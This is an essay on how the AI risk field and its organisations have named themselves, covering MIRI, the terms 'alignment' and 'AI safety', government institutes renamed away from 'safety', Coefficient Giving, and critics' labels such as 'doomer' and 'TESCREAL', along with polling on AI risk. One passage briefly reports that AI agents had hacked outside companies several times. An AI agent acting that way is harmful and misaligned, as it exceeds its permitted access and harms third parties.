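In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, asked LessWrong readers to *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. He said a potential supporter had sent an AI researcher a summary of the institute's mission and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention accelerating change. LessWrong readers had already named the institute's offshoot, the Center for Applied Rationality, after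 the staff said in *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!* that they had no ideas good enough to test.

Muehlhauser first offered four names. Several readers liked "The Center for AI Safety", which a separate organisation has since taken. "Beneficial Architectures Research" made people think of better buildings or earthquake safety. "The I.J. Good Institute", named after the statistician who first proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, sounded prestigious to one reader and like a religious charity to another.

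One reader wanted a more general name about reducing existential risk, so that outsiders would see the institute's focus on AI as a conclusion it had reached by comparing dangers. The reader suggested that GiveWell would have looked less impartial if it had called itself "GiveToMalariaCauses".

Another reader had seen an eminent academic dismiss the institute because of its name. Someone replied that the academic might have dismissed it anyway after a closer look, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. Any anecdote about an off-putting name leaves it unclear whether the person would have accepted the ideas under a different name.

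Muehlhauser had told readers that the institute would almost certainly keep its name for at least another year. But in December 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute had launched with Kurzweil in 2006, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. The sale had made a new name necessary, and market research only helped to choose it.

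According to MIRI's announcement, researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They had also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI pointed out that university research centres, such as the Stanford AI Laboratory, usually have general names.

The announcement doesn't say how many researchers thought this or which other names they saw. Their reaction is still useful because they were the kind of people MIRI hoped to recruit, whereas the LessWrong readers mostly supported MIRI already. A name that states the cause may worry potential employees even if supporters like it.

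*The Singularity Wars* approves of the new name but suggests it might be too broad, because it would suit any AI research group, including one trying to build machine intelligence as fast as possible. It also likes that the name avoids "artificial intelligence", a term the software industry had shunned since enthusiasm for the field collapsed in the early 1990s. That is no longer an advantage, because few software companies would avoid the term today.

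### Successive names for the field

The field has changed its name more often than MIRI has. The term "Friendly AI" came from Yudkowsky, who in 2001 defined it as the study of how to ensure that AI systems able to plan and act in the real world benefit people and don't harm them. His definition covered any way of achieving good behaviour, but the word "friendly" suggested that the whole problem was to give a machine kind motives. In 2012 one LessWrong reader worried that outsiders would picture androids making friends with people.

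"AI safety" has no clear inventor. It was on Muehlhauser's list in 2012, but the AI researcher David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, dates its adoption to around 2015. He thinks people adopted the term to make concern about existential risk more respectable by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

Krueger thinks this partly worked, but it also let researchers use the name without sharing the original worry. When he became a founding research director of the UK government's AI institute, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Some people tried to separate "short-term" from "long-term" safety, a distinction Krueger disliked because it assumed that existential danger was far away.

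MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a more neutral replacement for "Friendly AI". Neither liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem". Russell suggested "alignment", and in November 2014 he wrote about "the value alignment problem" in an essay. According to a timeline in the discussion of *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a newsletter and an online forum for researchers adopted the term in 2018, Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020, and the author Brian Christian used it in the title of a book that October. By then Russell had gone back to "control", which he used in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

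In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that people invented the term "alignment" for the hard technical problem of making an AI system share your goals closely enough that you can safely let it act for you. But Russell used it to mean giving AI good goals, while MIRI used it to mean getting good results by any technical means. If engineers couldn't remove an AI's hostile goals but made it too bad at deception to act on them, MIRI would count this as alignment research, but the AI would not be aligned in Russell's sense. Other people use "alignment" for getting an AI to do whatever its operator wants, even if the operator has bad intentions.

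The relative reputations of "safety" and "alignment" have changed too. In his 2021 PhD thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. "Alignment" is also more obscure. An economics teacher at Smith College much preferred "AI safety" when teaching undergraduates because it was far clearer to newcomers.

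According to Krueger, people popularised "AI existential safety" to stop "AI safety" from losing its original meaning. In the discussion of *Don't call it AI alignment*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI described "AGI existential safety" as the most popular of the fairly unambiguous terms, and was happy to use it until somebody found a better one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person.) But people easily shorten the phrase to "AI safety", which brings back the ambiguity.

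Yudkowsky then promoted the name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is hard to confuse with research on self-driving cars. MIRI (2023) used it in a post on its website, followed by "alignment" in brackets. The name never caught on widely, partly because it is awkward. It also refers only to AI killing everyone, which some people who worry about AI don't expect, and leaves out a permanent tyranny run with the help of AI.

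A name that makes the field more respectable attracts people with other interests, who then use it for their own work. "Notkilleveryoneism" has kept its meaning partly because hardly anyone else wants to use it. Advocates may therefore be unable to find a term that is popular, respectable and precise.

### Governments drop "safety"

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to eWeek, the institute's stated goal was to explore "all the risks", including social harms. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse.

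Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Yet the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that quotes him, narrowed the institute's official remit by announcing that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study the criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Kyle's statement could still be roughly true if the institute had done little work on bias before. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

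Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the head of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He added that the models themselves, as well as the people who misuse them, might become dangerous, and that the country must not ignore this. People worried about losing control of AI therefore had reason to think that the institute still covered the problem, even though "security" doesn't obviously suggest it. Kyle claimed that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but he cited no survey.

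Outsiders interpreted the change differently. TechRadar's headline, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, makes the new remit sound narrower than it was, since cyber-attacks were only one item on the government's list. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted the institute's partnership with a defence ministry laboratory as a turn towards the military and national security. Both were reacting to changes in policy as well as to the change of name.

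On 3 June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The British had replaced "safety" with "security" in their institute's name, but the new American name has no word that suggests danger.

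The American centre's tasks changed less than its name did. Its staff were to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, test whether AI systems posed risks to national security, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in systems from rival countries. An institute with "safety" in its name could have done all of this. But the centre was also supposed to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards, two tasks that have more to do with trade than with safety.

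MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* emphasised the removal of "safety" from the name, but also reported that Lutnick had indicated he would not abandon safety concerns. By contrast, Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He was writing for an advocacy group that had reason to want that mission to survive. The centre remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

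### "AI safety" or "AI security"?

By about 2026, Krueger thought the main problem with the term "AI safety" was political. He wrote that the Trump administration and technology interests had associated it with "wokeness" so they could dismiss widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. He thought developers had made this easier by aiming much of their early safety work on chatbots at racial and gender bias. Some people had responded by calling their work "AI security".

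Krueger wasn't sure how well the attacks on "safety" had worked, and he did not think confusion over the term had done too much damage to debate about AI. The word is still in the title of the International AI Safety Report, which covers a wide range of risks. Krueger's views are the impressions of one well-placed researcher, who had no survey of what voters or politicians thought of either term.

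The words "safety" and "security" also suggest different problems. Airport security looks for people carrying bombs, while air safety also covers engine failures and tired pilots. "AI security" therefore fits the danger that terrorists will use AI to design a virus better than the danger that an AI system will escape human control without anyone intending harm. A computer specialist may think of another problem, such as protecting an AI system from hackers. An advocate who adopts "security" to get conservatives to listen may find that those listeners have a different danger in mind.

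Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing "AI safety" with "AI security", "AI alignment" or "AI existential safety". The nearest evidence is in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, Rethink Priorities' report on the pilots described earlier. "AI safety" did well there, but respondents were comparing it with other causes, not with other names for the same cause. The ratings also predate the renamings of 2025 and don't show what American Republicans think of the term. Researchers could test this by describing the same programme for testing AI models to all respondents, calling it "safety" for half of them and "security" for the rest, and comparing the results within each party.

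### How Open Philanthropy changed its names

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs. When it took the name Open Philanthropy Project, GiveWell explained that "open" meant the project was both open to many possible causes and open about its work.

Open Philanthropy's staff once called one half of their grantmaking "near-termist" and the other "longtermist". The organisation renamed the near-termist half "Global Health and Wellbeing", partly because the old term gave the false impression that this work didn't value future generations. It later changed "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks" because, according to its *Glossary of Terms*, the risks could also threaten many people in the near future and the new name better matched "Global Health and Wellbeing".

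*Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) offers a less flattering explanation. Its author noticed several organisations making similar changes and guessed that they did so almost entirely because of worries about public relations. He thought the new term might attract more money but harm longtermist projects that have nothing to do with catastrophes, and make the community's thinking less clear.

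The official reason is plausible, and an organisation can choose a name because it is both more accurate and better liked. Giving What We Can made a similar change, and one of its researchers denied that the motive was public relations. The aim was to describe causes that donors with different values could support for their own reasons. But the critic's worry about excluded projects remains, since some longtermists would rather work on political institutions.

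On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives three main reasons:

- Many outsiders thought it was the same thing as Good Ventures, the foundation that had provided most of its money, although it increasingly worked with other donors.
- People confused it with better-known organisations. Some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought it belonged to the Open Society Foundations.
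- "Open" no longer fitted so well. In its early years it had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it couldn't keep this up as it grew.

The managers hired a naming agency but were prepared to keep the old name if they didn't find one they loved. They chose "coefficient" because a coefficient in mathematics multiplies whatever it is paired with, and they hoped to multiply the effect of donors' money in the same way. They also liked that "co" suggests collaboration and "efficient" suggests cost-effectiveness.

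On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought that the word "coefficient" in the organisation's new name sounded complicated and that most people wouldn't know what it meant. Another pointed out that most people would never hear the explanation of the name, and would have been more confident in it if the organisation had tested it on its intended audience. This seems a fair criticism, although that audience consists largely of very rich donors, who are hard to survey. The new name is also much more general than the old one, so critics can't accuse the organisation of failing to live up to it.

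### Why before-and-after comparisons can't isolate a name

People might naturally judge these decisions by what happened afterwards. MIRI's winter fundraiser raised $230,000 and ended ten days before the institute announced its new name. If the next fundraiser had raised twice as much, the new name might have looked like a success.

But MIRI changed much more than its name at the time. It had sold its conference and handed its work on rationality to the Center for Applied Rationality so that it could concentrate on research. MIRI's *March Newsletter* also announced a new website, more research workshops and the departure of a staff member after "major changes" to its public communications strategy. Donors might have given more because they liked any of these changes, or because AI was in the news, which would have happened under either name.

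Existing trends also make it hard to isolate the effect of the new name. On the day of the change, Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that donors other than Good Ventures had given more than $100 million through the organisation in 2024, and more than twice as much so far in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Another doubling in 2026 would only continue the growth it had already achieved as Open Philanthropy. On the same day, the organisation turned its programmes into funds that any large donor could join, which could attract money whatever its name was.

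The timing of a name change isn't random either. An organisation may be more likely to reconsider its name after a bad year, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one anyway. The governments' name changes are even harder to assess, because the governments changed their policies at the same time. A conservative politician who now thinks better of the American centre may like its new name or its instructions to oppose foreign regulation.

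MIRI could have learned more in 2012 by sending the same job advertisement to a few hundred researchers, using the old name for a randomly chosen half and a new name for the rest, and comparing the number of replies.

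## Names used by critics: doomer, TESCREAL and effective altruist as an accusation

Coefficient Giving could hire an agency to help it choose a new name, but it has no control over what its opponents call it. In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration began using "effective altruism" as an accusation against people who warned about AI. Commentators were already calling such people "doomers", and some critics on the left preferred "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven ideologies. Each label describes who is behind a warning, accurately or not, and people who hear it may dismiss the warning without asking whether it is correct.

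### How a label works as a source cue

Most people cannot check claims about advanced AI themselves, so they rely partly on what they know about the speaker. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on subjects such as whether anyone could soon build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students read that an article came from a source they trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read that it came from one they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The net share who moved towards the article's view was 23 per cent with trusted sources and 7 per cent with distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered what they had read but no longer connected it with its source.

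A political party's endorsement can be even more influential. For *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge either a generous welfare plan or a strict one. Liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one, as long as nobody mentioned a party. When Cohen told them which party supported the plan, they followed their own party almost regardless of what the plan contained, but believed they had judged it on its merits.

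A much larger experiment suggests that arguments still persuade people. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023), in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, showed 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 issues. Some were also told that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument persuaded them about as much whether or not they were told their leader disagreed. If hostile labels work in the same way, calling somebody a doomer would make listeners agree with her less overall but would not make her arguments less persuasive. However, the participants were shown the arguments, whereas outside an experiment a label may stop people from reading any further.

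None of these three experiments used "doomer", "TESCREAL" or "effective altruist", so their results are only a rough guide. Americans have known the two main parties all their lives, but only 1 or 2 per cent of them can explain what effective altruism is. The name has few associations for nearly everyone else, so an attacker has to supply some or rely on their own reputation. For example, a Republican who has never heard of effective altruism but hears that Trump's officials despise it has received an ordinary party cue.

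### "Doomer"

In the 2000s, people on internet forums about declining oil supplies used "doomer" for somebody who expected industrial civilisation to collapse. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a depressed young man who smokes and has given up on the world. Around 2023, it became common to call people worried about AI "doomers". The word came partly from those people themselves, since AI researchers had been asking one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on an AI catastrophe.

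"Doomer" describes a real group of people, who think that building superintelligent AI is likely to end in disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, called their 2025 book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A short word for this view is useful, and journalists don't always mean it as an insult. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), a guide to the main figures in the debate, uses it as the name of one side.

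People also use "doomer" for anyone who takes the danger seriously. This groups together people who disagree a great deal, such as someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 95 per cent. The older meaning also involved giving up, but campaigners would have no reason to demand a ban on superintelligence if they thought doom was certain. The loosest meaning would cover most Americans. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

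Some people have accepted the word "doomer", or at least "doom". Liron Shapira, who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, calls his podcast *Doom Debates*. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer in 2025 that being called a doomer made him very angry. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that by September the president's allies were still presenting him as the face of doomerism.

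### "TESCREAL"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the term "TESCREAL", which they set out at length in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Gebru had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an optimistic branch of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence to arrive and want to help it go well. Modern cosmists hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through space.

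Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build AGI, and that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Torres, who knows the movement from the inside, recalls in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that a colleague at a Cambridge centre for existential risk called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019. Torres disagreed at the time but mostly agreed a few months later.

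There is good evidence that the seven ideologies in TESCREAL share a history. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association four years before he published his definition of existential risk. Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians' mailing list, and both his institute's original name and the 2003 wiki page on effective altruism referred to the Singularity. Transhumanism probably helps explain why the field's founders thought so much about populations in distant galaxies.

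It is hard to infer a person's goals from the label "TESCREAL". Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI development to go faster, jokingly called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI development. An effective altruist who only buys bed nets may have no views about the Singularity. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the concept to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored people on the left who are hopeful about technology.

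Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, quotes a description of the TESCREAL bundle as a "fuzzy" set with a core faith and fluid borders. This is a reasonable description of a family of ideas, but if its borders are fluid, knowing that someone belongs to it doesn't tell you which of its beliefs they hold.

Wallens uses the label to cast doubt on the warnings of autumn 2026, though she allows that individual motives may vary. She also asks how AI would kill everyone, and why companies that fear extinction don't shut their systems down. These are better objections, and they don't depend on any link to transhumanism.

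### One resignation and a White House memo

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he was worried about unsafe practices and thought people underestimated what AI could do. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

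Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had also given up his equity to leave. Coxon told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

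Within a week the story was about much more than Coxon. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk called for slower development after AI agents had hacked outside companies several times. The digital rights group Fight for the Future said that "doomerism" was going mainstream.

The administration responded at once. On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax". The same week, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Pentagon official Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. *Behind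 the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo then began circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there. The memo, which Curi and Caputo obtained, accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.) It also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried. It named Amodei among the people who had built the movement, but did not directly connect him with the other items on the list. The adviser seems to have understood that "effective altruism" would mean little to most conservatives until someone linked it to things they already disliked.

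Officials had other reasons for attacking Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused the Pentagon's demands to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" was being used to force the military into submission, which sounds more like a complaint about that dispute than about charity. Forlini adds that the administration feared falling behind China and hurting a stock market that depended on AI companies.

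Anthropic's leaders had already tried to distance themselves from the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, had said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology. Neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist, though *Time* found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Disowning the label gave the Amodeis little protection, because critics could still point to those ties.

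### Goertzel's version of the Coxon story

Ben Goertzel, who is trying to build AGI himself, first took Jacob Coxon's resignation at face value but changed his mind a week later. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a committed doomer before he joined the industry, not a programmer who became alarmed by his own work, as reporters had described him. Goertzel also thinks that Coxon's network helped him stage a media event.

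Goertzel's evidence starts with Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. The college had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme for people working on the long-term future. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, funded the programme. Goertzel also points out that 80,000 Hours had long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within, and that Coxon now hoped to do public advocacy.

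Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt, calls him "the real thing technically" and admits that he couldn't confirm the size of the scholarship.

If the scholarship is real, it is decent evidence that Coxon cared about the long-term future before he worked on large AI models. The fellowship is weaker evidence, because people don't necessarily share the beliefs of everyone who funds their college. Neither is strong evidence of a coordinated campaign. Coxon could have had like-minded friends, picked a good moment and still written the post on his own initiative. Giving up his equity suggests that money wasn't his motive, although someone who wanted to make a striking public gesture might do the same.

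Goertzel's case also shows how loose these labels are. He wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, which makes him a representative of the "C" in TESCREAL, so Gebru and Torres would group him with the effective altruists he was attacking.

### Attacks from opposite sides

The White House memo portrayed effective altruism as a fringe, cultish movement that was frightening people about AI. In the same month, Torres called the movement "a dangerous cult" for almost the opposite reason. Torres regarded Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation and feared that its stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars.

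Gyauch-Lewis (2026) also criticized effective altruism, but from the left, arguing in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. On this account, effective altruists serve the technology industry, whereas Sacks complained that they were trying to restrict it.

Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended the day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion. That same day, Netflix released a drama about Bankman-Fried, and more than 100 people, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

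Several writers criticise effective altruism for being too close to the AI industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, writes that it has also become too open to handing the future over to AI, and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) focuses more on the temptations of wealth, and suggests that utilitarians are good at persuading themselves that whatever benefits them is also for the general good. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, complains that the movement took its methods from development economists and now uses promises of charity to excuse reckless business.

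Both kinds of critic could be partly right. A company can sincerely warn that a technology is dangerous while getting rich from building it, and Anthropic does both. But "effective altruists" can be both slowing AI down and speeding it up only if the name covers people who are doing different things, which it does. On 19 November, some people with ties to the movement were celebrating at Nasdaq while others may well have been in the crowd outside the company's offices. Critics who want to hold someone responsible would do better to name the people they mean.

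The attacks also crossed party lines. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and that its claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

### When it matters who is speaking

Many of these attacks rely on the argument that we should discount a warning because of the group it comes from. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. But a claim's origin is sometimes relevant, most obviously when the speaker asks us to take her word for it.

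Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI company is being reckless, and then one of its engineers resigns in alarm. If the engineer had no strong views about AI beforehand, you might guess that he had a 10 per cent chance of resigning like this from a reckless company and a 1 per cent chance from one that wasn't. His resignation is then ten times as likely if the company is reckless, so your odds that it is reckless rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71 per cent.

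If Coxon had been worried about AI for years and was looking for a reason to speak out, he might have had a 30 per cent chance of resigning from a reckless company and a 15 per cent chance of resigning from a careful one. His resignation would then be only twice as likely if the company is reckless, so your probability that it is reckless would rise from 20 to about 33 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Goertzel's account, if correct, makes Coxon's alarm weaker evidence. The alarm is still some evidence of recklessness, so it gives you no reason to think the company safer than you did before he resigned.

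Agreement between people is weaker evidence when they share a background. Hubinger agreed with Coxon's warning, but he used to work at MIRI and had probably accepted many of the same arguments long before. His words still carry some extra weight because he was publicly criticising his own employer while he worked there.

None of this applies to an argument that people can check for themselves. Coxon said companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Anyone can ask whether AI companies are under such pressure, whether companies in other industries have cut corners under similar pressure, and whether regulation could prevent it. The answers would be the same if Goertzel had made the argument and Coxon had opposed it.

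A warning often combines factual claims with arguments. If Coxon said that Anthropic had skipped a particular test, that claim would depend on his honesty and on what he was in a position to see, even if everything he concluded from it was logical. A group with an agenda may also publish only the arguments that suit it. The source of an argument is therefore a good reason to look for objections, but showing that the argument is wrong still requires finding one.

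The same standard applies to people who say there is no danger. Huang sells the chips that AI companies use, Goertzel wants to build AGI, and Trump had staked a good deal on faster AI development. If listeners discount Coxon's testimony because of his scholarship, they should also discount reassurances from people with much more money at stake.

### Is extinction a sales pitch?

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their products sound extraordinarily powerful. Investors have put vast sums into a business that may not pay off, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds capable of handling everyday tasks such as email. He says the warnings have this effect whether or not the speaker intends it, and he accepts that the danger may also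 be real.

This is some reason to discount what executives say. A chief executive about to sell shares might talk about extinction because he believes the risk is real or because such talk impresses investors, so his statements are weak evidence of his motive. The prospectus for Anthropic's flotation warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies also include alarming warnings in prospectuses because securities law makes it risky to omit them.

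The argument is much weaker against people with nothing to sell. Coxon gave up his shares. Yudkowsky's institute was warning about superintelligence in the early 2000s, when nobody had such a product to advertise. A company can still profit from someone else's sincere warning, which may be what Serazio means by an unintentional pitch. But in that case the speaker's motive gives us no reason to doubt the warning. Even if every executive were lying to attract investors, that would only make their statements poor evidence. We would still need to look at what AI systems can do and how well their makers can control them.

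People can distrust those giving a warning and still believe it. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of Fight for the Future, says we can't really trust anything "self-interested billionaires" say, but calls for strict regulation because the technology is dangerous. She wants lawmakers to consult independent experts and the communities most affected.

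Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47 per cent (73 + 74 − 100) must therefore share the fear and distrust the most prominent people voicing it. If the warnings are meant to sell AI to the general public, they don't appear to be working very well, since 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, though investors may respond differently.

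### Did the attacks change anyone's mind?

To find out, a pollster would need to ask the same questions before and after mid-September 2026, with separate questions about the danger and the group. The polls from that autumn come closer to meeting these requirements for the danger than for the group.

Forlini writes that feeling against AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cites the *Politico* figure of 63 per cent. But a single poll can't show growth, and most of the people in this one probably hadn't heard of the attacks when they answered. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result on 16 September, two days after Trump called the danger a hoax.

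Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is higher, but the pollster asked whether people were *concerned* that AI could threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with than a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Quinnipiac's own polls are a better comparison, and answers to its question about whether AI would do more harm or good in people's lives had hardly changed since March. Events in between included Coxon's resignation, the companies' warnings and the attacks, and some of their effects could have cancelled each other out. Still, the polls show no sign that the public had stopped worrying, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

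Opinions on AI risk divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in about September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a separate poll, taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

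Trump's cue to his party probably doesn't explain this gap, because liberals could have changed their minds at any time in the three years, and the attacks had lasted only about a week. Conservatives were also about as worried at the end of that period as at the start, so the gap came from the change among liberals. The attacks may have stopped some Republicans from becoming more worried, or deepened the division later in the autumn, but the figures can't show either.

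There is less evidence about effective altruism itself. The last large survey before the attacks, reported in *Wave 2 of Pulse* for Rethink Priorities (Jamie E and Moss, 2025), took place in the spring of 2025. A lot could have changed in the following 18 months for reasons unconnected with Trump.

*The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), an October article in Peter Singer's newsletter, defends the movement with a more recent figure, citing *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. People who know the principles are an unusual group, however, and many who claim to know them don't, as *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* found in 2023. The attacks may also have changed who belongs to that group. If they led Trump's opponents to read about effective altruism for the first time, support among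 people familiar with it could have risen without anybody changing their mind.

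## Warning of extinction or of everyday harm: tests of messages about AI

On the day that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, Natasha Lennard attacked the same warnings from the left. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), she found it suspicious that the heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown just as Americans of all parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Whatever the executives believed, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm that AI was already doing.

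Some people who fear extinction also want advocates to talk about it less, because they think the message doesn't work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should start with jobs and children instead.

These two claims are hard to reconcile, since a message that doesn't interest the public can't draw much public attention away from anything else. Both could still be true if the warnings interested politicians but not voters. Researchers have tested the claims on ordinary people but not on politicians.

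### Do readers forget about present harms?

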